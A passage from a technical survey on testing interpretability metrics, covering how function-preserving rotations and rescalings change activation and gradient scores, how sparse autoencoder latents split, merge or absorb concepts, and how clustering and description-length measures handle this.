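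Implementations can lose part of the invariance. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to stabilise the inverse. This keeps the result invariant to rotations but not to shears. It also doesn't centre the word vectors, so the result changes if we add the same vector to all of them, although this doesn't affect the model's predictions.

The evidence that these angles reflect meaning is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on word vectors without whitening produced completely different features with no coherent meaning, though the comparison rests on inspecting examples. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the predicted orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even between concepts that should not be orthogonal. We would expect this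 in a space with thousands of dimensions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore informative only if related concepts give clearly larger values.

### A count that depends on the coordinates

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) demonstrates in detail that one measurement fails the criterion. The measurement comes from a pipeline that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. The pipeline finds the main directions, called components, along which the passage's token activations vary, and measures how much of the answer's activations lies along them.

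The pipeline uses *parallel analysis* to decide how many components to keep. The activations form a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Shuffling each column separately preserves the values in every coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The pipeline makes 50 shuffled copies and keeps the first component if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the first component's variance in the copies. It then compares the second component with the second components of the copies, and so on, stopping at the first component that fails.

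The reference depends on the coordinates. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the expected covariance of a shuffled copy is $S$ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of $S$, which are the variances of the components, but it changes the diagonal.

Karasan's example uses activations that vary along a single direction, with variance 1. In the first matrix, that direction is the first axis, so the columns have variances 1, 0 and 0. Shuffling doesn't change the variance of the only active column, so the reference equals the observed value. The component doesn't exceed the reference, so the count is 0. In the second matrix, the direction is $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$, and the columns have variances 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Shuffling breaks the correlations between columns, and with enough rows the first component of a shuffled copy has a variance close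 to 4/9. The observed variance of 1 is well above this, so the count is 1. At the 95th percentile, 40 rows are enough. The entries of both directions sum to 1, so a rotation that LayerNorm permits turns one matrix into the other.

More shuffles don't help, since they only estimate each reference more accurately. Karasan's Theorem 3 shows that the problem extends beyond this recipe. Consider any procedure, random or not, that builds a reference from the activation matrix alone. It cannot satisfy all three of these demands:

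- The reference has exactly the same values in every coordinate as the original.
- If we rotate the data, the reference rotates in the same way.
- The reference has a different covariance matrix from the original.

To prove this, take any direction and rotate the data so that that direction becomes the first axis. By the first demand, the reference for the rotated data keeps the values along that axis. By the second, the reference for the original data therefore keeps the values along the chosen direction. This applies to every direction, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem the values along all directions determine the whole distribution. The reference therefore contains the original rows, perhaps in another order, so its covariance is the same.

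Two data points are enough to show the conflict. Shuffling one column can turn $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Each column still contains 1 and −1, but the values along the diagonal direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ change from 1.41 and −1.41 to 0 and 0. If we had rotated the data beforehand to make this diagonal an axis, the first demand would have ruled out this result.

Any reference must therefore violate one of the three demands. Random normal data with the same total variance violate the first, shuffling columns violates the second, and shuffling whole rows violates the third. The theorem covers models with RMSNorm, because its proof requires every rotation to preserve the output, and it doesn't exclude references built from other data. The conflict affects feature scores when their chance level is set by shuffling the coordinates of the residual stream. Shuffling the activations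 of latents that transform with the coordinates avoids the problem.

### How often the decisions change

Karasan tested the complete pipeline on five small open models. Four use RMSNorm (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B), and Pythia-1B uses LayerNorm. The passages came from three question-answering collections on finance, scientific papers and general knowledge. Each question had one passage with the annotated evidence and one without it. For every model and collection, he used 20 questions to set a decision threshold and 50 others to test it. He rotated each model in five ways, for 75 comparisons in total. Before taking any measurements, he checked on test prompts that the rotated models chose the same output tokens as the originals and that their numerical outputs agreed to within about one part in ten thousand.

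| Outcome over the 75 comparisons | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Passages whose component count changed | 0.79 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| Passages whose classification changed | 0.26 | 0 to 0.44 |
| Questions for which the two passages swapped order | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.24 |

Random shuffling doesn't explain these changes. Karasan reran the analysis on the four RMSNorm models with new shuffles but no rotation. The count changed for 74 of 1,200 passages, and the classification didn't change for any passage.

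A further control isolated the effect of the reference by omitting the full pipeline's division of each column by its standard deviation, which also depends on the coordinates. Without this step, rotation leaves the observed variances exactly the same, yet 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed. The results differed little across 72 combinations of the number of shuffles, the percentile, the stopping rule and the choice of layers.

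The figure of 0.79 includes every change, however small, so it makes the problem sound worse than it is. The typical change was 2, on a typical count of 39. The 0.26 matters more because it concerns the verdict a user would see. It might have been lower if Karasan had set the threshold again after each rotation. But no threshold can fix the swapped pairs, where the rotation changed which passage scored higher.

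Two alternative scores that use only inner products between activations avoided the problem, changing by less than one part in ten million when the coordinates changed. They separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score, with median areas under the ROC curve of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the original.

The study has one author and tests one pipeline on a sample of rotations. For the RMSNorm models, the rotations came from a structured family that tends to spread variance evenly over the coordinates. The rates could differ for other rotations or larger models. The proofs don't depend on the sample, but they show only that counts can change, not how often they will.

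### Scores computed from weights or gradients

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same kind of argument against a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise. Many researchers thought that *flat* minima of the training loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, lead to better performance on new data. The paper showed that rescaling ReLU units can make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the network's output.

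Rescaling a network's weights can change the second derivatives of its loss without changing its output. One example is a network with output $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and loss $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, for an input and target of 1. When both weights equal 1, the second derivative of the loss is 2 for each weight. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, the network computes the same function, but the second derivative for $w_2$ is 200.

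The result refuted common definitions of flatness but left open whether a better one predicts generalisation. Researchers have since developed measures of flatness that rescaling can't change. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) still finds a strong case for favouring flat minima, although its synthetic tasks include sharp models that generalise perfectly.

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies the argument to scores computed from a layer's weights alone. Multiplying one layer by $b$ and dividing the next by $b$ preserves the function but multiplies the first layer's squared norm by $b^2$, so scores based on such norms can be made arbitrarily large or small. This rescaling does not change one prominent score, $\alpha$, which describes how quickly the distribution of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ falls off and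 depends only on their ratios. Its proponents say that values from 2 to 6 indicate a well-trained layer.

To test $\alpha$, Mason-Williams and colleagues used layers that can be reset to their initial values with little loss of accuracy. In 100 small networks trained on handwritten digits, resetting these layers often left accuracy high while $\alpha$ moved far outside the recommended range. Replacing other layers with random values ruined some networks even though their $\alpha$ stayed near 5. This is good evidence that $\alpha$ doesn't track performance, but it isn't strictly a failure of the criterion, because resetting a layer preserves accuracy only approximately and doesn't guarantee the same output on every input.

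Scores based on gradients fail the strict test. Engineers often rank attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and remove the lowest-ranked heads. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplies a head's query weights by $c$ and divides its key weights by $c$. The outputs stay the same, but the query gradient is divided by $c$ and the key gradient is multiplied by $c$. If both gradients had length 1, the head's combined score was $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and with $c = 2$ it becomes $\sqrt{0.25 + 4} \approx 2.06$. Rescaling can make the score of any head with nonzero gradients arbitrarily high, so Kim can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the function.

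In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling never changed the predictions, but the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the worst case, 22 heads were removed from each of two equivalent forms of a film-review classifier, and four of the 22 differed between the forms. After removal, one form had an accuracy of 50.92 per cent, close to guessing, and the other 94.84 per cent.

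Kim chose these rescalings, and some were much stronger than the imbalances found in public models, where balancing the weights required factors between 0.84 and 1.08. Even a mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but the gap was less than one point on the film reviews. Equivalent forms also arise in ordinary engineering. Karasan and Kim both note that some compression methods rotate or rescale a model's internal coordinates before reducing its size, so an auditor may receive a model in different coordinates from those its developer analysed.

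Several corrections pass the test. Multiplying the length of each gradient by the length of its weights cancels the factor $c$. Rescaling every head to a standard balance before computing gradients also works, as does removing each head and measuring the effect directly. Gradients with respect to the input need no correction because they depend only on the function the network computes. After balancing, both forms of every model lost the same heads, but Kim notes that removing those heads can still reduce accuracy.

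## Testing a score when concepts are split or merged

The previous tests kept the same set of latents. A second sparse autoencoder trained on the same network may divide the concepts differently, for example with separate latents for algebra and geometry where the first had one for mathematics. We can make such a change by hand and check whether a score moves in the right direction.

### Ways to divide a concept

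Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text. In the table, 1 means a latent is active on a text and 0 means it is inactive.

| Arrangement | Latent | Algebra | Geometry | Poetry | Cookery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | mathematics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Splitting | algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | geometry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplication | mathematics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | mathematics again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
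| Merging | mathematics or poetry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nesting | mathematics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorption | "mathematics" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Split latents represent one concept on different inputs, while duplicate latents represent it on the same inputs. Absorption is a distorted form of nesting, in which the general latent does not activate on algebra inputs and the algebra latent carries the content of both latents.

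Absorption and splitting produce different activations only when mathematics has more than two branches. A general latent that misses only algebra still fires on geometry, arithmetic and statistics, so anyone who inspects its strongest activations will label it "mathematics" and overlook the missing algebra.

### Two monotonicity axioms

To join two latents, replace them with one that is active whenever either of them was. Two axioms then seem natural:

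- Joining latents that carry the same concept should not lower the score.
- Joining latents that carry different concepts should lower it.

Both axioms presuppose a list of concepts. Joining duplicates loses nothing under any list, but joining the algebra and geometry latents erases a distinction, which is harmless only if the list doesn't contain it. The DCI scores with a linear probe show the effect of the list:

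| Factors on the list | Latents | Disentanglement (modularity) | Completeness (compactness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, poetry | algebra, geometry, poetry | 1 | 0.68 |
| mathematics, poetry | mathematics, poetry | 1 | 1 |
| algebra, geometry, poetry | algebra, geometry, poetry | 1 | 1 |
| algebra, geometry, poetry | mathematics, poetry | 0.58 | 1 |

In the first row, the probe for mathematics relies equally on two of the three latents, so completeness is $1 - \log_3 2 = 0.37$ for mathematics and 1 for poetry. The split representation is therefore modular but not compact, because each latent depends on a single factor but mathematics is spread across two latents. The "duplicate" test function produced the same result.

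Compactness alone violates the second axiom, since it stays at 1 when we join algebra and geometry in the last two rows. Modularity satisfies both axioms here, but only because the first is weak. The first axiom requires only that joining the pieces of a concept not lower the score, so a score that ignores splits satisfies it.

### One latent per input

Ignoring splits is dangerous. Suppose each input activates exactly one latent, and define *purity* as the share of inputs that belong to the most common concept on their latent. If we cut a latent in two, and the pieces contain $n'_c$ and $n''_c$ inputs of concept $c$, then

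$$\max_c n'_c + \max_c n''_c \;\ge\; \max_c\,(n'_c + n''_c),$$

so cutting can never lower purity. We can keep cutting until each latent responds to a single input. Purity is then 1, whatever the concepts are, although the dictionary (the set of latents) has only memorised the data. Reconstruction can also be perfect, with just one active latent per input, so the usual scores without known factors don't prevent this either.

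Modularity scores penalise some kinds of splitting but not others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, are enough, with two active on each input. Nine latents for the combinations, such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so a penalty on active latents favours them. The "blue square" latent is perfectly pure for blue and for square, but it is equally informative about colour and shape, so Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is 0 for it and 1 for each of the six simpler latents. Modularity doesn't detect splits within a single factor, such as dividing mathematics into ever smaller branches.

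### Constraints from clustering

Researchers who compare clusterings, which are divisions of a data set into groups, have faced this problem for longer. If each input activates one latent, the latents form a clustering, and the concepts form the reference clustering to compare it with. Amigó and colleagues (2009) proposed four constraints, which translate to latents as follows:

- **Homogeneity:** separating different concepts that share a latent should raise the score.
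- **Completeness:** joining latents that carry the same concept should raise the score.
- **Rag bag:** adding an unrelated input to a latent that already responds to a jumble should do less harm than adding it to a clean latent.
- **Size versus quantity:** removing one input from a large concept's latent should do less harm than breaking up many small concepts.

The second constraint is a strict form of the first monotonicity axiom, and purity violates it. Amigó and colleagues found that BCubed satisfies all four constraints. For each input, precision is the share of inputs on the same latent that have the same concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the same concept that are on the same latent. The BCubed score is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

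Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, took the opposite route and asked which axioms single out one measure. Let $d(C, C')$ be a distance between two clusterings, and let $C \times C'$ be the finer clustering formed by all their overlaps. The axioms are:

1. The distance is symmetric.
2. Going from one all-inclusive cluster to single items costs the same in total whichever clustering $C$ we pass through.
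3. $d(C, C') = d(C, C \times C') + d(C', C \times C')$, so the distance is the cost of some splits plus the cost of some mergers.
4. If we only split clusters, the distance is the average cost within each original cluster, weighted by its size.
5. Dividing everything into $K$ equal clusters costs $\log K$.

The only distance that satisfies all five is the *variation of information*,

$$d(C, C') = H(C \mid C') + H(C' \mid C).$$

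If $C$ contains the concepts and $C'$ the latents, the first term is the uncertainty about the concept given the latent, which merging raises. The second term is the uncertainty about the latent given the concept, which splitting raises.

Take the four texts, with mathematics, poetry and cookery as the reference concepts, and consider three faulty dictionaries:

| Fault | Variation of information (bits) | One-to-one matching error | Purity | BCubed |
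|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry on separate latents | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Poetry joined to mathematics | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Algebra alone, geometry joined to poetry | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The matching error is the clustering counterpart of MCC. It pairs every concept with a different latent and measures the fraction of inputs left outside the pairs. The error is 0.25 in all three cases, even though the last dictionary contains both a split and a false merger. Meilă reports that this measure violates axioms 2 and 3, and gives an example from image segmentation, where breaking a patch off a segment is a smaller mistake than breaking it off and attaching it to another segment.

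The variation of information has no upper limit, because $\log K$ grows with $K$. Meilă shows that even if axiom 5 only requires that the distance not fall as $K$ grows, every distance measure that satisfies the axioms is a multiple of the variation of information. A bounded score that depends only on the relative sizes of clusters must therefore violate at least one axiom. The unadjusted Rand index is bounded, but it violates axiom 4 because it weights the distance within each cluster by the square of that cluster's share. Splitting a concept that occurs in 1 per cent of inputs gets a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so the index barely changes when a rare concept is split.

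Meilă's axioms also conflict with the rag-bag constraint. Suppose one latent responds to four mathematics texts and another to four texts on four other subjects. A ninth text, on yet another subject, must go to one of them. The variation of information is $(5\log_2 5)/9 = 1.29$ bits either way, but the constraint requires a worse score when the text goes to the clean latent. The axioms determine the distance up to a constant factor, so no score can satisfy both the axioms and the constraint. For someone who inspects latents one at a time, the rag-bag constraint is the better one to keep, because the jumbled latent was already useless.

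Several latents can be active on the same input, so they don't fit an ordinary clustering, which assigns each item to only one cluster. According to the abstract of Meilă's *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, variation of information also applies to soft clusterings, in which an item can belong partly to several clusters. An autoencoder's activations aren't fractional memberships, so an evaluator would have to decide how to convert them.

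### A latent cut into equal pieces

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate how a split affects the similarity between activations. A latent in one dictionary has activation $z \ge 0$. A second dictionary replaces it with $k$ latents, each equal to $z$ on its own part of the inputs and zero elsewhere. All of them have the same decoder direction, so their contributions add up to the original and nothing is lost. The similarity between two latents is

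$$\rho(h, h') = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h h']}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h'^2]}}.$$

If the original latent has mean squared activation $m$ and piece $i$ has $m_i$, the numerator is $m_i$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{m\,m_i}$, so $\rho = \sqrt{m_i/m}$. With $k$ pieces of equal mean squared activation, $\rho = 1/\sqrt k$, which is 0.707 for two pieces and 0.316 for ten. A one-to-one matching can use only one of the pieces, so a perfectly preserved feature may look almost unrelated to its counterpart.

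This similarity is not quite the Pearson correlation used in MCC, because it doesn't subtract the means. For a yes-no concept present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, the Pearson correlation with one of $k$ equal pieces is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{k-p}}.$$

For mathematics and algebra in the first table, $p = 1/2$ and the correlation is 0.58. For a concept in 1 per cent of inputs, the correlation is 0.705, so the distinction hardly matters for rare concepts. The version of MCC that compares decoder directions shows no loss, because every piece has a cosine of 1 with the original.

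### Transport plans for splits and absorption

Suvorikova and colleagues replace one-to-one matching with a *transport plan*, which can divide a latent among several counterparts. The plan is a table of amounts $P_{jk}$ like the one in Khosla and Williams's soft matching, except that each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total energy instead of an equal share. The chosen plan minimises

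$$\sum_{j,k} 2(1 - \rho_{jk})\,P_{jk}$$

plus a penalty of strength $\varepsilon$ that spreads the amounts more evenly.

For the split, the only possible plan sends a share $m_i/m$ of the original latent to each piece, which accounts for all of it. But the transport cost for $k$ pieces is still $2 - 2/\sqrt k$, or 0.59 for two pieces and 1.37 for ten, where the maximum is 2. Because the total cost penalises harmless splits, an auditor who wants to avoid penalising them needs to look at the plan.

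We can use the nested and absorbed arrangements from the first table to see how the plan represents absorption. In the nested dictionary, both latents have activation 1 wherever they are active, and their directions are orthogonal. In the absorbed dictionary, the algebra latent points halfway between the two directions and has activation $\sqrt2$, which gives the same reconstruction. The energies are $1/2$ and $1/4$ in the first dictionary and $1/4$ and $1/2$ in the second. After dividing by the total, the plan is:

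| From the nested dictionary | To the remaining "mathematics" latent | To the absorbing algebra latent |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| algebra | 0 | 1/3 |

The mathematics latent had half of its energy on algebra texts, and half of that latent goes to the absorbing latent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these two fractions agree in general under idealised conditions: the specific concept always implies the general one, the two activations are proportional where both occur, and the comparison contains only these two latents on each side. The agreement is exact only in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents compete for the same energy, so a similar fraction can have other causes.

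Suvorikova and colleagues compare autoencoders that differ in their random seed. In one small story-writing model, a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75 per cent of its energy to a latent with the same top tokens in another run. That amount made up only 54.76 per cent of the receiving latent. We would expect this if the first latent were a piece of the second, but nobody knows the model's true features. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that these fractions don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

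The comparison also depends on the texts. For the same five autoencoders, the average transport cost was 2.6 per cent higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. Weighting by energy doesn't confine the comparison to the strongest latents. In larger models, the weak latents that supplied 10 per cent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the transport cost.

### Absorption in first-letter tasks

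Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, coined the term "feature absorption" and showed how training produces the effect. Their toy model has four features with orthogonal directions. Feature 0 occurs in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of their directions.

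The sparsity penalty explains this. With separate latents for features 0 and 1, an average of $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ of these latents are active per input. Absorption reduces the average to $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$ without making the reconstruction worse.

A score based on decoder directions barely changes. The latent for feature 0 still has exactly the right direction, the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.707 with feature 1, and the other two latents match their features exactly. The average after matching is $(1 + 0.707 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.93$, although the first latent misses a fifth of the inputs on which its feature occurs. Its precision is also perfect, because it never fires without the feature. The misses lower its recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires, to 0.8.

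The same thing happens in real language models. Chanin and colleagues tested whether latents could identify the first letter of a word, a task with known correct answers. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for "starts with S" reached an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on the word "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. Its cosine with a linear probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed its component along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, which is good evidence that this component carried the spelling information.

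To measure how often absorption occurs, Chanin and colleagues first separate it from ordinary splitting. They add latents to a sparse probe one at a time and count a split whenever the F1 score rises by more than 0.03. For the letter L, they found separate latents for the lower-case and capital forms, which they consider harmless because both are easy to identify. They then look for words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the split latents. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer and its cosine similarity with the probe exceeds 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

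They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that absorption is widespread. The method also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed content or the main latent fires weakly, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word determines its first letter, but the toy model suggests that absorption could occur in any hierarchy of concepts.

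### Dictionaries of different sizes

The monotonicity axioms would be easier to apply if autoencoders converged on one correct list of concepts. Leask and colleagues call a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They tested completeness and atomicity on autoencoders of different sizes.

One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added new information, and if it got worse, the latent had repeated information already there. A latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller autoencoder predicted the result fairly well, with a threshold near 0.7 for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768 latents, so the smaller one was incomplete. One of the 657 responded to the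 phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

One test of whether latents are atomic used a second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 *meta-latents*. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of the meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five in 73 per cent of 1,000 cases, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so large parts of many latents may not be combinations of simpler ones.

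These results show that a larger dictionary adds missing concepts but also creates new compounds. A score based only on agreement with a larger dictionary would reward both. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

### Agreement between training runs

Uniqueness requires a different test, since two runs of the same size can also differ. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply the decoder-direction version of MCC to pairs of runs. They call the resulting score the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) and argue that researchers should report it routinely.

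On the language model Pythia-160M, PW-MCC reached about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. This is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. These cosines do reflect content to some extent. When a language model compared written explanations of matched latents, it rated the closest pairs 8.28 out of 10 for similarity of meaning and the most distant 1.71.

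In one of their synthetic experiments, with 80 true features and 160 latents, the match with the true features was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different sets. Surplus latents can therefore lower agreement between runs even when every true feature has a good match. High agreement isn't conclusive either, since two runs can have the same absorption.

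### Pricing a split by description length

Instead of forbidding splits, a score can charge for them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a code for sending activations to someone else and prefer the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

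$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per input. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of naming an active latent, so each mention becomes more expensive as the dictionary grows. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

This formula doesn't rule out a dictionary with one latent per input. With a million inputs, such a dictionary would need only $7 + 20 = 27$ bits per input. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to send the decoder because they become negligible per input as the data set grows, which is true for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data. If each decoder entry also takes 7 bits, the memorising dictionary needs another 5,376 bits per input, for a total of 5,403. The ordinary autoencoder's decoder adds only 134,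 for a total of 1,539. An auditor who uses description length to prevent memorisation should therefore include the decoder.

For smaller changes, we can compare the exact entropies. Let $H(p)$ be the entropy in bits of a yes-no variable with probability $p$, and suppose that two concepts each occur in 10 per cent of inputs. Two latents need $2H(0.1) = 0.94$ bits. We could instead use three latents that never fire together, for "first only", "second only" and "both". If the concepts are independent, the three latents need 0.95 bits, slightly more than two. If the concepts occur together in 9 per cent of inputs, the three need only 0.60 bits, so the compound latent is worth having. A sparsity penalty would be lower for three latents in both cases, because it counts only how many are active.

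Minimizing description length does not by itself prevent absorption. In the first table, mathematics has probability 0.5 and algebra 0.25. Coding the nested latents separately takes $H(0.5) + H(0.25) = 1.81$ bits, while the absorbed pair, in which the mathematics latent does not fire on algebra, takes only $2H(0.25) = 1.62$. A third scheme, which codes algebra only when mathematics is active, takes $H(0.5) + 0.5\,H(0.5) = 1.5$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this kind of code is always shorter than one with mutually exclusive latents. Description length therefore favors nesting only when both the autoencoder and the code allow one latent to be the parent of another.

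Someone must still choose the level of detail, because the shortest description depends on how much error is acceptable. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, holding the reconstruction error fixed. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Wider autoencoders had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower ones had latents that looked like small fragments. Strokes are a sensible result, but they are the best choice only for that error and those images.

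In the mathematics example, if the tolerance were loose enough to lose what is specific to algebra, only a single latent for mathematics would remain, which takes 1 bit to encode. A user who needs to detect algebra would have to know in advance that it matters and set the tolerance low enough to prevent this.

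## Testing a score against correlated factors, extra dimensions and noise

The tests so far changed the codes or the network behind them. A score can also be wrong because of the evaluation, for example when the factors are correlated in the test data or the sample is small. Joshi and colleagues studied such errors with hand-written encoders instead of trained ones, so they knew in advance what each score should be.

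### Encoders with known answers

Joshi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of factors: those that are independent, those that are correlated but still partly free to vary, those that are an exact function of one other factor, and those that are an exact function of several others together. Their example uses the temperature, resistance, current and voltage of an electrical circuit. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage equals current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely.

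They tested nine encoders, which would look like this with two factors:

| Encoder | Example |
|---|---|
| Rescaled factors | $2z_2,\ -z_1$ |
| Bent factors | $\tanh z_1,\ z_2^3$ |
| Linear mixture | $z_1 + z_2,\ z_2$ |
| Too few codes | $z_1$ |
| Duplicates | $1.3z_1,\ -0.7z_2,\ 0.9z_1,\ -1.5z_2$ |
| Bent factors plus blends | $\tanh z_1,\ z_2^3,\ z_1z_2$ |
| Linear mixture with surplus codes | four different blends of $z_1$ and $z_2$ |
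| Distributed codes | $\sin z_1,\ \cos z_1,\ \sin z_2,\ \cos z_2$ |
| Null encoder | random numbers |

Most of the experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples. Joshi and colleagues judged the scores by four properties:

- **Correlation:** for a fixed encoder, the score does not depend on how strongly the factors are correlated.
- **Free factors:** the score is 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that can vary freely, and below 1 if it misses one.
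- **Surplus codes:** an encoder with extra codes gets the same score as one without them, provided both recover the same factors up to the same class.
- **Null encoder:** codes that are independent of the factors score close to 0, whatever the number of codes and samples.

No score met all four:

| Score | Correlation | Free factors | Surplus codes | Null encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson and Spearman) | fails | fails | fails | fails |
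| $R^2$ | meets | partly | fails | meets |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | fails | partly |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly |

### A rotation with correlated factors

In the running example, shape and colour were independent. Now give them a correlation $\rho$ and keep the same rotation. The codes then have variances $1 + \rho\sin 2\theta$ and $1 - \rho\sin 2\theta$, and

$$\operatorname{corr}(z_1, c_1) = \frac{\cos\theta + \rho\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1 + \rho\sin 2\theta}}, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(z_2, c_2) = \frac{\cos\theta - \rho\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1 - \rho\sin 2\theta}}.$$

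At 30 degrees with $\rho = 0.9$, the correlations are $1.316/1.334 = 0.987$ and $0.4160/0.4697 = 0.886$, so MCC is 0.936. The same encoder has an MCC of 0.866 when the factors are independent.

| Correlation of the factors | MCC at 30° | MCC at 45° | Linear $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.936 | 0.599 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.534 | 1 |

MCC rises at 30 degrees because shape and colour become nearly equal, so a blend of the two is nearly a multiple of either. MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes in the simulations. Joshi and colleagues state as a proposition that MCC tends to 1 for linear mixtures as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1.

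The 45-degree column is an exception. There the second code is $(z_2 - z_1)/\sqrt2$, so what the factors share cancels out. Its correlation with either factor is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ in absolute value, which tends to 0, so MCC tends to 0.5. The proof in the article covers mixtures of the form $z_2 + \varepsilon z_3$ and $\varepsilon z_2 + z_3$ with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, where the weights never cancel. The only exception mentioned there is two identical codes, but the 45-degree rotation is invertible and should fall under the proposition. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can also keep MCC low. At 44 degrees MCC tends to 1, but it is still only 0.65 at $\rho = 0.99$. We therefore can't correct a reported MCC for correlation by simply assuming that it is too high.

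In this example, DCI disentanglement with raw linear weights stays at 0.05 for a 30-degree rotation, whatever the correlation between the factors. The inverse rotation always recovers the factors exactly, so the weights don't change. Joshi and colleagues found the score near zero for almost any mixture and call this a false negative. A low score is correct for a claim about single codes, so the better objection is that a value this close to zero can't distinguish a lossless mixture from noise.

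### Definitions that allow for dependence

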